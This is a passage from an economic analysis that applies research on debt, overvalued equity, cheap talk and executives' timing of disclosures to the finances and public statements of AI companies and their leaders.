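Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that economists had neglected the benefits of debt. In his account, managers should return free cash flow, the cash left after funding every worthwhile project, to shareholders. They are tempted to keep it because growth brings them power and higher pay. They can promise future dividends but later cut them. If they instead borrow and give the proceeds to shareholders, they must pay interest every year or face bankruptcy, which leaves them less cash to waste.

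His main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and companies had more cash than good places to drill. They kept exploring, and he cites estimates that each dollar they spent produced from less than 60 cents to 90 cents of value. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker. Takeovers and the threat of takeovers later pushed several oil companies to borrow heavily, return cash to shareholders and cut exploration.

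If this theory applied to AI companies, debt would make their leaders more selective about data centers and training runs. But Jensen's mechanism requires a company to pay out what it borrows to shareholders. When Oracle borrows to build data centers, or a leasing company borrows to buy chips for Anthropic, the loan increases spending now and limits it only later. Jensen also excluded fast-growing companies that have very profitable projects and no spare cash. Investors already examine such companies each time they need money, so debt adds less discipline. Meta, which could spend $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021, fits his theory better than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

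Whether AI companies have free cash flow in this sense depends on whether the next data center will earn more than it costs. If it will, the money for it isn't spare, but if not, the industry is repeating the oil companies' mistake on a larger scale. The current year's accounts can't show which is true, because most of the expected profit is years away.

### The profits behind a $1.5 trillion price

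An investor who buys a share that pays no dividends can earn a return only if its price rises. For investors to earn 10% a year, a company worth $1.5 trillion today must be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years (1.5 × 1.1¹⁰). If its shares then sell for 25 times annual earnings, the company must make a profit of about $156 billion a year. That profit is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

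The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Yearly return that investors require | Value needed in ten years | Annual profit at 25 times earnings | Annual profit at 15 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $3.0 trillion | $118 billion | $197 billion |
| 10% | $3.9 trillion | $156 billion | $259 billion |
| 15% | $6.1 trillion | $243 billion | $405 billion |

These figures assume that the company issues no more shares. If it increased the number of shares by a fifth to pay for computing, the $156 billion would become $187 billion. The figures are also averages over all possible outcomes. If investors thought that Anthropic had a one-in-four chance of success and would otherwise be worthless, it would have to bring in about $620 billion a year if it succeeded. A fair price can therefore turn out to have been far too high most of the time.

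The same arithmetic shows why the dates in leaders' statements matter so much. If investors came to expect the $3.9 trillion in fifteen years instead of ten, the company would be worth about $930 billion today, or 38% less. Dario Amodei's shares would be worth about $7.6 billion less than at the offering price. Delaying everything by three months would reduce the company's value by only 2.4%, or $35 billion. So if a three-month delay to one model cut the share price by 10%, investors would have to be reacting to more than the delay itself. They might think that a competitor will take the customers, or that the company has a problem it hasn't disclosed.

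### Defending a price that is too high

Jensen had once treated stock markets as a remedy for bad management. In 2005, after the collapse of Enron and many internet companies, his *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* described how markets could cause bad management when equity is overvalued, meaning that shares are priced above what the company's likely results can justify. He was concerned with large overvaluations, of 100% or 1,000%.

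By definition, a company in this position can justify its price only by luck. Its leaders enjoy the high price at first, because the press admires them and capital is cheap. When they realize that ordinary good management will not produce the expected results, they look for ways to make the company appear to be growing. They may buy other companies with their expensive shares, start risky projects that investors like, and eventually falsify the accounts. Jensen guessed that Enron was really worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed the $30 billion trying to defend the other $40 billion.

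The online toy seller eToys shows that a high valuation can trap honest leaders too. On its first day of trading in 1999, the value of its chief executive's shares rose to $850 million, and he told his finance chief, "This is bad. We're going to live to regret this." The company then built enough capacity for $500 million of sales, never sold more than $200 million, and filed for bankruptcy less than two years after listing. Cheap capital had created the free cash flow problem even though the company had no profits to waste.

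Jensen argued that paying managers in shares makes this worse because it gives them more reason to keep the price up. He recommended rules that stop them from selling soon. Anthropic's founders must hold their shares for up to a year after the listing, which is short compared with the decade over which the company must earn enough to justify its price. Jensen also advised boards to consult short sellers (investors who profit when the price falls) and leaders to talk the price down when it climbs too high, as Warren Buffett has done at Berkshire Hathaway. He admitted that a chief executive who proposed this to a typical board would probably lose the job. Amodei would be harder to replace because of the founders' votes, though he would still answer to employees and investors.

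One weakness of the theory is that nobody can be sure in advance that a company is overvalued. Jensen's test is whether managers believe they can deliver the results the price requires. Leaders who sincerely expect AI to transform the economy would pass that test even if the price later proved far too high. He noted that optimistic managers will eventually run into the same trouble, because they still cannot produce the results.

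### Inflating results that investors already discount

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice the future for this quarter's figures even when investors know about it. Economists often argue that managers have no reason to do this, because alert investors will notice.

In his model, investors use this year's earnings to predict later ones. A manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by neglecting customers or charging too much. She plans to sell some of her shares, so she cares about the current share price. Investors know how much a manager in her position will inflate earnings, and they subtract that amount when they value the company. If she didn't inflate earnings, they would subtract it anyway and undervalue the company. So she inflates them, and the company loses future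 earnings even though investors aren't misled.

She keeps inflating until one more dollar now costs this much next year:

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

Here r is the annual return that investors require, π is the fraction of her shares that she sells each year, and α is the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast. If r is 10% and she never sells, the answer is $1.10, which is the efficient level. If she instead sells a tenth of her shares each year and α is one half, the answer rises to $1.83. The fraction π can also stand for a company's need to sell new shares, so companies that depend on outside money are under more pressure.

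Stein thought that start-ups might escape much of this, because investors can learn little about a company's future from its current earnings when its main product doesn't exist yet. He quotes a joke among analysts of young technology companies: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." But investors in AI developers watch other figures, such as revenue growth.

*Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models that case. A manager divides her effort between raising sales and raising the profit on each sale. Investors who think she is pursuing growth judge her ability mostly by growth, which gives her a reason to continue. As the market fills up, cutting costs becomes the better use of her time, but she keeps pursuing growth because a disappointing sales figure would hurt the share price. She eventually changes course, too late and too sharply. Amazon followed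 roughly this path, pursuing growth at almost any cost for four years and then focusing on lowering costs for nearly two.

Safety work raises neither sales nor margins in the short run, so both strategies would tend to crowd it out at a company whose leaders care about the current share price. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic could add to that pressure.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

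Leaders can also try to influence the share price with public statements. A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners cannot check it. A forecast that AI will surpass humans by a certain year is close to cheap talk, at least until that year, when listeners can check it.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant to explain how cheap talk can still be informative. If she would hate a job beyond her ability, she will describe her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the harder job regardless of her ability, because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from her claims.

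Most cases lie between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly differ from the listener's can credibly report only a range that contains the truth. Suppose Mara, the founder of Larkfield, knows how many years her software will take to match human translators. Investors think any date in the next twelve years is equally likely. They also know that Mara wants them to believe in a date one year earlier than the true one.

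Investors cannot trust an exact date from Mara, because she would always subtract a year. But they can trust her to choose between "soon" and "not soon" if they take "soon" to mean within eight years, or four on average, and "not soon" to mean eight to twelve years, or ten on average. If the true answer is nine years, Mara would like them to believe eight, which is closer to ten than to four, so she truthfully says "not soon". If the answer is seven, she would like them to believe six, which is closer to four, so she truthfully says "soon". "Soon" is the more attractive claim and also the vaguer one, since it covers two-thirds of the possible dates. If Mara wanted investors to be wrong by three years or more, they would learn nothing from her.

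Under this theory, when a leader has a large stake in the answer, a precise date deserves little more belief than a vague one. The model assumes, however, that listeners know how much the speaker wants to mislead them. Even after looking up how many shares Amodei owns, investors would not know how much he cares about the price.

### What silence gives away

Other models assume that listeners can check claims, so speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to articles that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. One result in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) is that buyers assume the worst about anything a salesman withholds.

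Suppose three AI companies run the same safety test and score 90, 60 and 30. If all three keep quiet, customers will assume that each scored the average, 60. The company with 90 therefore publishes its score. Customers now assume that the silent companies average 45, so the company with 60 publishes too. Only the company with 30 stays silent, and customers can then infer its score.

This reasoning requires that customers know each company ran the test, that publishing costs nothing, and that no company has another reason for secrecy. AI companies often don't meet these conditions. A developer might not have run a particular test, or might fear that the details would help attackers. Commercial secrecy can also explain missing information, as with the revenue targets that Anthropic redacted. Silence is more revealing when a company stops publishing a result that its competitors still publish.

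Leaders' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive do not fit this model, because a leader has no document that would prove the date.

### One claim for investors and regulators

Mara could not limit her interview to one audience. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that this may make a speaker more honest. In one of its examples, a company speaking privately would always tell bond-raters that it is profitable and its union that it is not, so neither would believe it. In public, a claim that helps the company with one audience hurts it with the other, so it may do best by telling the truth.

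A leader who claims that powerful AI is near may attract investment, but also regulation. The figures below are invented.

| | Powerful AI really is near | It really is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if investors believe it is near | 8 | 4 |
| Cost if regulators believe it is near | 6 | 6 |
| Net gain from claiming that it is near | 2 | −2 |

A leader gains less from convincing investors that powerful AI is near when the claim is false, because they will leave once the products fail to arrive. She would always make the claim if she spoke only to investors and always deny it if she spoke only to regulators. When both are listening, she does best by telling the truth, and both can believe her. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

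The result depends on how much regulation costs. If the cost is 3 instead of 6, she gains from claiming that powerful AI is near whether or not it is true, so listeners learn nothing from the claim. If the cost is 9, she always denies that powerful AI is near. The common argument that leaders would not invite regulation unless they were sincere therefore holds only if they expect the regulation to hurt them. If they expect weak rules, or rules that burden smaller rivals more, making the claim does them little harm and may even benefit them.

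A second audience can also destroy honest communication, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A leader might tell a regulator in confidence about a flaw that both want to fix, but deny it in public because investors would hear. This is an argument for confidential incident reports. A leader may also prefer to stay vague when investors are already buying and regulators are holding off on action, because a clear answer in either direction could only upset one of them.

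Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation and assume that the speaker knows the truth. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding another audience changes what speakers communicate. The subjects played a simple game, whereas AI leaders address many audiences over years and can tell investors one thing in a meeting and regulators another.

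### Warnings that cost something

A warning becomes more credible when the leader giving it also takes an action that an insincere leader would find too costly. Economists call such an action a costly signal. A high cost alone does not make a signal credible, since a rich company can afford expensive publicity. The action must cost an insincere leader more than she would gain from it, but cost a sincere leader less than she would gain.

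Suppose a reputation for taking danger seriously is worth 10 to a company, because it attracts customers and researchers. A leader who thinks her new model is safe would lose 14 in sales by delaying it. A leader who fears that it will cause a disaster expects to lose most of those sales anyway, so the same delay costs her only 6. Only the second leader will delay, so outsiders can infer from a delay that a leader fears a disaster. If the delay cost each leader 3, both would delay and outsiders would learn nothing about what either believes.

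A delay is therefore good evidence only if the model was ready, customers wanted it and the company had enough chips to serve them. A company could give stronger evidence by granting an outside body the power to halt a release, provided the company could not easily withdraw that power. In Jensen and Meckling's model, an owner similarly pays for an audit so that lenders will trust her. Support for a law is a costly signal if the law would restrict the speaker's own company as much as its rivals. The Anthropic founders' charitable pledges are weak signals because they can be revoked, and would become stronger as the founders gave the shares away. Even then, the gifts would be little evidence of whether the founders believe their warnings.

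### Conflicting predictions and doubtful assumptions

Economic theories make different predictions about a heavily indebted AI company. If Jensen (1986) is right, the company would spend less and choose its projects more carefully. If risk-shifting dominates, it would bet on riskier models as its finances worsen, and if debt overhang dominates, it would stop investing in anything safe. Which prediction holds depends on how close the company is to insolvency and whether it spent the borrowed money or paid it out to shareholders. Studies of indebted companies in other industries can test these predictions.

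Predictions about leaders' speech also conflict. Jensen's account of overvalued shares implies that leaders will make bolder claims as the share price rises further above what the company can deliver. Stein's reasoning suggests that investors will learn to discount such claims, but that leaders will keep making them because investors would discount a modest forecast just as much. Farrell and Gibbons's work suggests that the likely cost of regulation matters most, so leaders should become less willing to say powerful AI is near when strict rules seem likely. A leader who says what she believes would not change her forecast for any of these reasons.

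Several of the models' assumptions fit AI developers poorly. The debt models treat shareholders and creditors as different people, but Amazon holds both shares and notes in Anthropic, and Broadcom is a shareholder, supplier and potential lender to Anthropic. Jensen pointed out that investors who hold a company's debt and shares in equal proportions have no reason to favor either. The proportions at Anthropic are far from equal, but the overlap should still weaken both risk-shifting and debt overhang. Most of these models also assume that managers serve shareholders or their own wealth, while Anthropic's directors may weigh a public purpose and OpenAI's must put the mission first on safety questions.

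The models of debt leave out harm to the public. A lender who expects the owner to gamble can charge more interest, which gives the owner a reason to take less risk. People whom an AI system might injure have no loan contract through which to charge the owner for that risk.

The models of speech assume that the speaker knows the truth, or at least much more than the listener. An AI leader knows her company's unreleased results, but she may know little more than an informed outsider about when AI will surpass humans. If she is sincerely wrong, she might still delay a profitable model, keep all her shares and give investors and regulators the same date. Listeners who correctly judged her to be sincere would then be misled if they relied on that date.

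## What statistical studies find about heavily indebted companies

In theory, a company with debt trouble might take bigger risks, pass up sound projects or spend more carefully. Economists have tested these predictions on thousands of US companies, using data from before the AI boom. The main difficulty is that companies don't borrow at random. If heavily indebted companies invest less, the debt may be the cause, or the business may have been failing anyway. The better studies therefore look for an event that changed the debt, or the rules about it, for some companies but not for similar ones.

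### A ruling that changed directors' duties

Becker and Strömberg (2012), in *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts*, studied the 1991 *Credit Lyonnais* ruling, which said that the board of a company near insolvency owes its duty to the whole enterprise. The ruling set a precedent only for companies incorporated in Delaware, which made up about 44% of the 6,608 companies in the paper's 1991 data. A company with headquarters in Texas can be incorporated in Delaware, so from 1992 the directors of two neighboring competitors could have different duties to creditors. Directors heard about the change quickly. By March 1992, *Forbes* had reported that a director's responsibility shifts toward creditors when a company is in serious trouble.

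The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much Delaware companies changed after the ruling with how much other companies changed over the same years. One of the measures it compares is sales of new shares as a percentage of a company's assets.

| | 1989–1991 | 1992–1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware companies | 4.4% | 7.5% | +3.1 points |
| Other companies | 4.0% | 5.8% | +1.8 points |

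Both groups sold more shares after 1991, perhaps because the economy was recovering. Subtracting one group's increase from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, and leaves a difference of 1.3 percentage points that the ruling might explain.

The ruling should have mattered mostly to companies in trouble, so Becker and Strömberg split their sample by "distance to default". This measures how far the value of a company's assets is above its debts, relative to how much that value typically varies in a year. They counted a company as close to distress if its distance was below four. They also adjusted for company size, profitability and debt, and compared each company with its own average.

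After the ruling, Delaware companies closer to distress sold new shares worth an extra 0.89% of assets each year. Their capital spending rose by 0.48% of assets, or about 7% of its usual level, and the variability of their profits fell by about a ninth of its average. Boards seem to have become more willing to fund projects that partly benefited creditors, which fits Myers's theory of debt, and less willing to gamble, which fits Jensen and Meckling's.

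Lenders appear to have noticed, since the share of new Delaware bonds with any covenant fell by about 11 percentage points relative to other bonds. Shareholders gained too. Delaware companies' shares rose 0.6 percentage points more than other companies' shares on the day that news services reported the ruling. A duty to creditors can benefit shareholders, even though it limits their interests, if it makes borrowing cheaper or easier. Becker and Strömberg did not find lower interest costs, though their measure was crude.

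The study does not establish that the ruling affected investment more at companies in trouble. It counted about half of the sample as close to distress, including companies that were in little danger. A company whose assets are worth twice its debts, and typically vary by 20% a year, has a distance of about 3.5. At Delaware companies, capital spending rose by 0.48% of assets in the group counted as close to distress and by 0.31% in the healthier group. Given the margins of error, that difference could easily be chance.

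The risk result has a different problem, which is that profits became *more* variable at the healthier Delaware companies. Becker and Strömberg admit that they have no good explanation for this. The fall in risk among troubled companies also disappeared when they used two other definitions of distress. Their results for investment, share sales and risk still held after they adjusted for economic conditions in each state and industry, so a regional recession is an unlikely explanation.

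Becker and Strömberg found no significant reversal in companies' behavior after Delaware courts limited creditors' rights in 2004 and 2007. If fear of creditors' lawsuits had caused the earlier changes, companies should have reversed them. Becker and Strömberg point out that the later rulings still let directors defend themselves against shareholders who wanted extreme risks, and that at least one law firm kept advising boards in distress to serve the whole enterprise. On this reading, *Credit Lyonnais* mattered because it changed what directors believed they were allowed to do. The public benefit statute gives directors similar permission, so it might influence AI companies' boards even though almost nobody can enforce it.

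### Whether distressed companies gamble

Eisdorfer (2008) tested for risk-shifting by examining how companies' investment responds to uncertainty. Uncertainty normally gives a company a reason to delay an investment, such as a new factory, until it knows more. The shareholders of a distressed company have less reason to wait, since creditors would share the losses. Eisdorfer found that higher volatility increased investment by distressed companies, as risk-shifting theory predicts.

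Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 US oil and gas companies and reached the opposite conclusion. These companies must report separately what they spend on exploring for new deposits and on developing known ones. Exploration is much riskier. In his sample, 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of development wells.

The average company put 32% of its capital spending into exploration and related land. When a company's debt was in the highest quarter of the sample, that share was about 7 percentage points lower, a drop equal to 21.6% of the average. Companies also explored less in the year before they went bankrupt, although only 16 went bankrupt.

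Debt might not have caused these cuts, because a company that plans to take fewer risks can borrow more. An earlier draft of *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2015) addressed this problem by using the unexpected collapses in oil prices in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, for example, traders were paying about $94 a barrel for oil to be delivered that December, but the price in December was $41.

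Gilje compared companies with similar debts before a collapse but different mixes of oil and gas. The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% at the companies whose reserves lost the most value, and from 4% to 18% at the others. The harder-hit companies then cut exploration's share of their spending by about 24 percentage points more than the others. This is evidence against a general rule that companies gamble as they near default.

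Eisdorfer and Gilje disagree partly because they measured different things. Eisdorfer inferred a willingness to gamble from how much companies invested in volatile times, while Gilje could see which projects they chose. Gilje also found that two common measures of risk, the variability of profits and of share prices, were only weakly related to how much a company explored. Becker and Strömberg relied on similar measures, which is another reason to be cautious about their risk result.

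Gilje's study has this advantage but covers only one industry. He argues that gambling should be easier to find among oil companies than elsewhere, because they can drill a well in a few months and a large discovery could rescue them. But oil companies can also drill development wells, which are an unusually safe alternative. An AI developer that gave up its next model might have nothing comparably safe to invest in.

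Lenders may explain the rest of the disagreement. The companies in Gilje's study that cut exploration had more bank debt, shorter loans and stricter financial covenants. None of the covenants limited exploration directly, but a company that expects to need leniency from its bank has reason to avoid alarming it. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied US industrial companies after hurricanes and found that moderately distressed companies moved into riskier, less valuable lines of business. Highly distressed companies did not, because they had broken covenants and their creditors had gained control.

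The most dangerous stage may therefore come before a crisis, when shareholders already stand to gain from a gamble but lenders cannot yet stop it. A company with few covenants could remain at that stage longer.

### What lenders do after a broken covenant

In 2005 Digital Generation Systems broke a covenant that limited its debt. Its lenders agreed to overlook the breach, but they cut its credit line from $15.0 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could spend on equipment. The company had not missed a payment, and its cash flow was very strong the following year. A 2009 draft of *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, by Nini, Smith and Sufi, describes the case as typical. Lenders rarely demand immediate repayment after a breach, but the right to do so lets them bargain for other concessions.

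Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, measured how this bargaining affects investment. They studied US companies between 1994 and 2005 whose loans required a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. Suppose a loan requires a net worth of $1 billion. A company with $1.05 billion and one with $0.95 billion are in nearly the same condition, but only the second company's lender has the right to intervene. If investment drops sharply at the threshold, the lender's new power is a better explanation than the company's gradual decline.

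A breach lowered quarterly investment by about 1% of the company's physical capital, a 13% drop from the earlier rate. A simple before-and-after comparison would greatly exaggerate this effect. Among companies with the ratio covenant, average quarterly investment fell from 8.6% of capital before the breach to 5.1% afterward, but much of that fall probably came from the troubles that led to the breach.

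The size of the cut depended on the relationship between borrower and lender.

| Kind of borrower | Fall in quarterly investment, as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| New to the lender | 1.7% |
| Long-time customer | 0.2% |
| Borrows from one lender | 2.3% |
| Borrows from a large group of lenders | 0.3% |
| Holds a lot of cash | 2.1% |
| Holds little cash | 0.2% |

The result for companies with a lot of cash supports Jensen's view that lenders can restrain managers who have money to waste. Chava and Roberts warn, however, that their main result does not show whether the cuts were good for the companies. A lender can stop bad projects but also good ones whose rewards would go mostly to shareholders. They also inferred breaches from accounts and loan terms, which is a weakness because the database does not always record renegotiated limits.

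Nini and colleagues instead searched companies' SEC reports for admitted covenant breaches. In the published version of their paper (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012), 10–20% of nonfinancial US companies reported being in violation in any given year from 1996 to 2008. Most were not close to collapse. In the draft, the typical violator with a credit rating was rated BB, a grade at which fewer than 1% of companies default within a year. Among companies with more than $5 billion in assets, 23% broke a covenant at some point in the period.

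Chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after a breach. According to the 2009 draft by Nini and colleagues, boards forced out about 1.5% of chief executives per quarter in the year before a breach, more than 3% in the quarter of the breach and nearly 4% in the next quarter. Performance had already been falling for at least a year, but dismissals rose only when lenders gained their new rights. Companies also hired more turnaround specialists. At the doughnut chain Krispy Kreme, one replaced the chief executive as part of the concessions after a breach.

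The timing is good evidence of lenders' influence, but Nini and colleagues could not observe the private conversations. US law discourages lenders from managing a borrower directly, so they tend to offer advice that the borrower cannot realistically ignore. A breach may also embarrass a board into dismissing someone it already wanted to replace. The companies' cash flow and share prices improved afterward, which suggests that shareholders often benefited from the changes.

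Lenders can also influence who sits on the board. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* (Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano, 2018) found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after covenant violations, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors. At Anthropic, a lender that wanted a friendly director would need the cooperation of the trust or the founders, who control the elections. The lender could still agree to forgive a violation only if they appointed such a director, and they would have to decide whether the money was worth the appointment.

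### Accounting close to a covenant limit

A company near a covenant limit can cut its borrowing and spending, or it can change how its accounts look. Profit depends partly on accruals, which are amounts a company records before the cash arrives or leaves. Larkfield's covenant requires $1 million in cash, and accounting judgments don't change how much cash a company has. If the covenant had required a profit of $500,000, Larkfield could have met it by recording a sale early or by assuming that fewer customers would fail to pay.

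In *Debt covenant violation and manipulation of accruals*, DeFond and Jiambalvo (1994) studied 94 companies that had reported covenant violations. In the year before the breach, these companies' accruals raised reported profits by more than statistical models of normal accounting predicted, as one would expect if managers were trying to stay within their covenants' limits. But the models are unreliable for troubled companies, where unsold goods and unpaid invoices can pile up without any manipulation. The sample also excludes companies whose accounting choices prevented a breach, so it can't show how common the practice is.

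For companies that own data centers, an obvious accounting choice to examine would be how long they assume their chips will last. A company that spends $6 billion on chips records a cost of $2 billion a year if it assumes they will last three years, and $1 billion a year if it assumes six. After one year, the longer assumption makes its net worth $1 billion higher before tax. An executive who has chosen the longer assumption also has a reason to say in public that old chips will stay useful.

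A company that keeps honest accounts may still give up good investments to avoid breaching a covenant. *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment* (Adler, 2025) includes this effect in an economic model. In the model's simulation, covenants still raised total investment by 4.7% compared with having no covenants, presumably because lenders provide more money when they can intervene early. The figure depends on the model's assumptions.

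### Applying the results to AI companies

The borrowers in these studies were mostly far smaller than today's AI companies. In Chava and Roberts's data, the median loan was $20–25 million. Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic allows for notes of up to $42 billion, more than 1,600 times as much. CoreWeave is more like an ordinary indebted company than Anthropic is. Becker and Strömberg's results would apply to Anthropic only if its value fell enormously.

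The type of debt matters as well as its size. Nini and colleagues explain that bank loans usually require a company to meet its financial covenants every quarter, whereas bonds usually require this only when the company takes a specific action, such as borrowing more. A company that relies on bonds, as Oracle does, can therefore deteriorate for longer before its creditors gain any control. The LSTA, a trade association for the corporate loan market, summarizes an argument by legal scholars that loan terms have also become looser. The scholars add that Delaware decisions such as *Gheewalla* have made it easier for borrowers to act against lenders, for example by moving collateral out of their reach. If Aretz and colleagues are right that creditors restrain distressed companies, weaker creditor control should lead those companies to gamble more.

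Some of Anthropic's contracts contain terms that work a little like covenants, such as Google's revenue targets and Broadcom's higher interest rate during a breach. A bank that gains power over a struggling borrower usually wants it to spend less, but Google and Broadcom earn money when Anthropic spends, so they might use the same power to keep it buying chips. So although Chava and Roberts found that companies with a single lender cut investment most, a developer that depends on a few suppliers could face pressure to keep investing.

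The suppliers would also find it harder to carry out a threat than a bank with thousands of borrowers, which can lose one without much harm. Amazon and Broadcom have so much at stake in Anthropic that they have strong reasons to forgive a missed target. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle's own lenders would also have to choose between forgiving a missed obligation and carrying out a threat, possibly while other data center companies were in trouble and trying to sell the same kinds of chips. Gilje's study includes two crises that hit a whole industry at once, but oil companies do not normally finance their largest customers.

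None of the studies measures spending on safety. A company can reduce its investment by canceling a training run or by canceling tests, and the two would look the same in capital spending figures. Several lenders told Chava and Roberts that, after a breach, they steer companies away from growth projects and toward reliable short-term income. An AI developer can usually earn that income fastest from a model it has already trained. A lender in control might therefore stop the company from building a more powerful model, but also object to delaying the release of the one it has.

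## What studies find about share prices and executives' statements

Economists have also studied whether executives who gain from a higher share price change what they tell investors or when they tell them. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary listed companies before the AI boom. Cause is hard to establish because executives choose when to sell shares, just as companies choose when to borrow. If a chief executive announces good news and then sells, she may have planned the announcement around the sale, or she may have sold because the news had raised the price.

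### Good news in the months when chief executives sell

*Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using the dates on which chief executives' shares vest. Companies often pay executives in shares they cannot sell, or options to buy shares at a fixed price that they cannot use, until the award vests some years later. In April 2004, for example, Toys "R" Us awarded its chief executive 20,000 shares, half vesting in April 2006 and half in April 2007. The board could hardly have known in 2004 which month of 2007 would bring good news. If good news still clusters in vesting months, the executive's wish to sell is a better explanation than coincidence.

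Chief executives tend to sell shares as soon as they can. They sold some in 57% of the months in which their shares vested. Waiting is risky, because the equity vesting in such a month was worth $2.2 million on average, and in the worst tenth of months a company's shares fell by at least 14.5%.

Edmans and colleagues analyzed 337,547 company announcements. They separated announcements whose timing an executive can usually choose, such as product or client news, from those with a fixed timetable, such as quarterly results. In months when vesting made a share sale likely, companies released 0.57 more announcements with flexible timing, a 20% increase on the average of 2.79. Announcements with a fixed timetable did not increase. The extra news was positive in tone. Companies released less news in the months just before and after, which suggests executives delayed some announcements and hurried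 others.

Two checks support this reading. Companies released no extra news in months when the only awards to vest were options to buy shares at well above the market price, which nobody would want to use. They also released none six months after the vesting dates, so a yearly cycle is an unlikely explanation.

The 20% figure applies to sales caused by vesting, and most vesting months don't produce an extra sale. Vesting raised the chance of a sale by about 11 percentage points after adjusting for other influences. Multiplying 0.11 by the 0.57 extra announcements per vesting-related sale gives 0.06 extra announcements in the average vesting month, or about one every sixteen vesting months. The result is good evidence that some executives time the news, but it does not mean that most announcements in vesting months are made to help executives sell shares.

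Share prices rose after the announcements and then gave up part of the gain.

| Period from the announcement | Average rise in vesting months | Average rise in other months |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 days | 0.31% | 0.16% |
| First 16 days | 0.40% | 0.29% |
| First 31 days | 0.25% | 0.19% |

These figures exclude market-wide price movements. When an announcement came close to a vesting date, half of the chief executives' first sales came within five days after the announcement. Trading in the shares also increased briefly, which makes it easier to sell a large holding without pushing the price down.

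The typical gain was small. The average chief executive had $5.26 million of equity vest each year, and a 0.40% rise in its value comes to $21,040. Edmans and colleagues point out that this is similar to the profits in cases of illegal insider trading, although timing the news is legal. They do not claim to have found a serious conflict between chief executives and shareholders. A 0.40% rise in the value of Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic, at the offering price, would be about $80 million. But announcements raise prices partly by drawing attention to a company, and a company that journalists already cover every day has less attention to gain.

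In Stein's theory, investors know that managers inflate results, so they value the company lower to compensate. Edmans and colleagues found no sign of this skepticism. Investors reacted more strongly to news in vesting months than in other months, and they did not react less to news from executives who had timed their news before. One possible reason is that companies disclose vesting schedules in the footnotes of filings that few investors read.

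Executives sometimes have a financial motive to sound pessimistic. Stock options often let an executive buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant, so she gains if that day's price is low. Edmans and colleagues cite Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018), who found that managers gave gloomier guidance before scheduled option grants and more cheerful guidance afterward. They also cite Fich, Parrino and Tran (2015), who found no opportunistic timing connected with formal plans that let chief executives announce their share sales in advance.

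### More publicity before a share offering

A company about to sell new shares also benefits from a high price. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, studied listed companies that planned to sell more shares. Starting six months before the offering, these companies published far more information, particularly the kinds they had the most discretion over. Their current and future earnings did not account for the increase. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling in the offering.

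An innocent explanation is that buyers of new shares offer less because they worry the company knows something they don't, and the company can reassure them by publishing more.

Lang and Lundholm used share prices to tell whether companies' publicity before a share offering was reassurance or hype. Shares in companies that had kept publishing at a steady rate rose before the offering, compared with those of similar companies, and fell only a little when the companies announced it. Shares in companies that had sharply increased their publicity also rose, but then fell much more. Investors seem to have recognised the extra publicity as hype once they heard about the offering. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies that published more may also have had the most overpriced shares, which might have fallen anyway.

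Investors heard about these offerings directly but would have had to look up vesting dates, which may be why they corrected their view of the publicity so sharply. Investors in Anthropic can easily learn that its founders own billions of dollars of shares, so they may discount the founders' optimism more than Edmans and colleagues' results suggest.

The companies made no more forward-looking statements than usual before offerings, when securities law expressly discourages them. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* explains that the rules cover a vaguely defined "quiet period", thought to start when a company first considers an offering. Companies apparently promoted themselves in other ways that carried less legal risk, so a researcher who counted only formal forecasts around an AI company's listing could miss most of the promotion.

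### Large shareholdings and false accounts

Falsifying accounts is much worse than choosing a convenient day to release true news. Researchers disagree about whether large holdings of shares and options encourage executives to falsify accounts.

In *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007) studied companies that restated (officially corrected) their accounts at the end of the 1990s stock market bubble. A misstatement was much more likely if the chief executive had very large holdings of in-the-money options, which let the holder buy shares for less than the market price. It was also more likely if the company was raising new debt or equity, if a loan covenant on interest payments constrained it, or if the chief executive chaired the board. Efendi and colleagues take these findings as support for Jensen's theory that managers go to great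 lengths to defend an overvalued share price.

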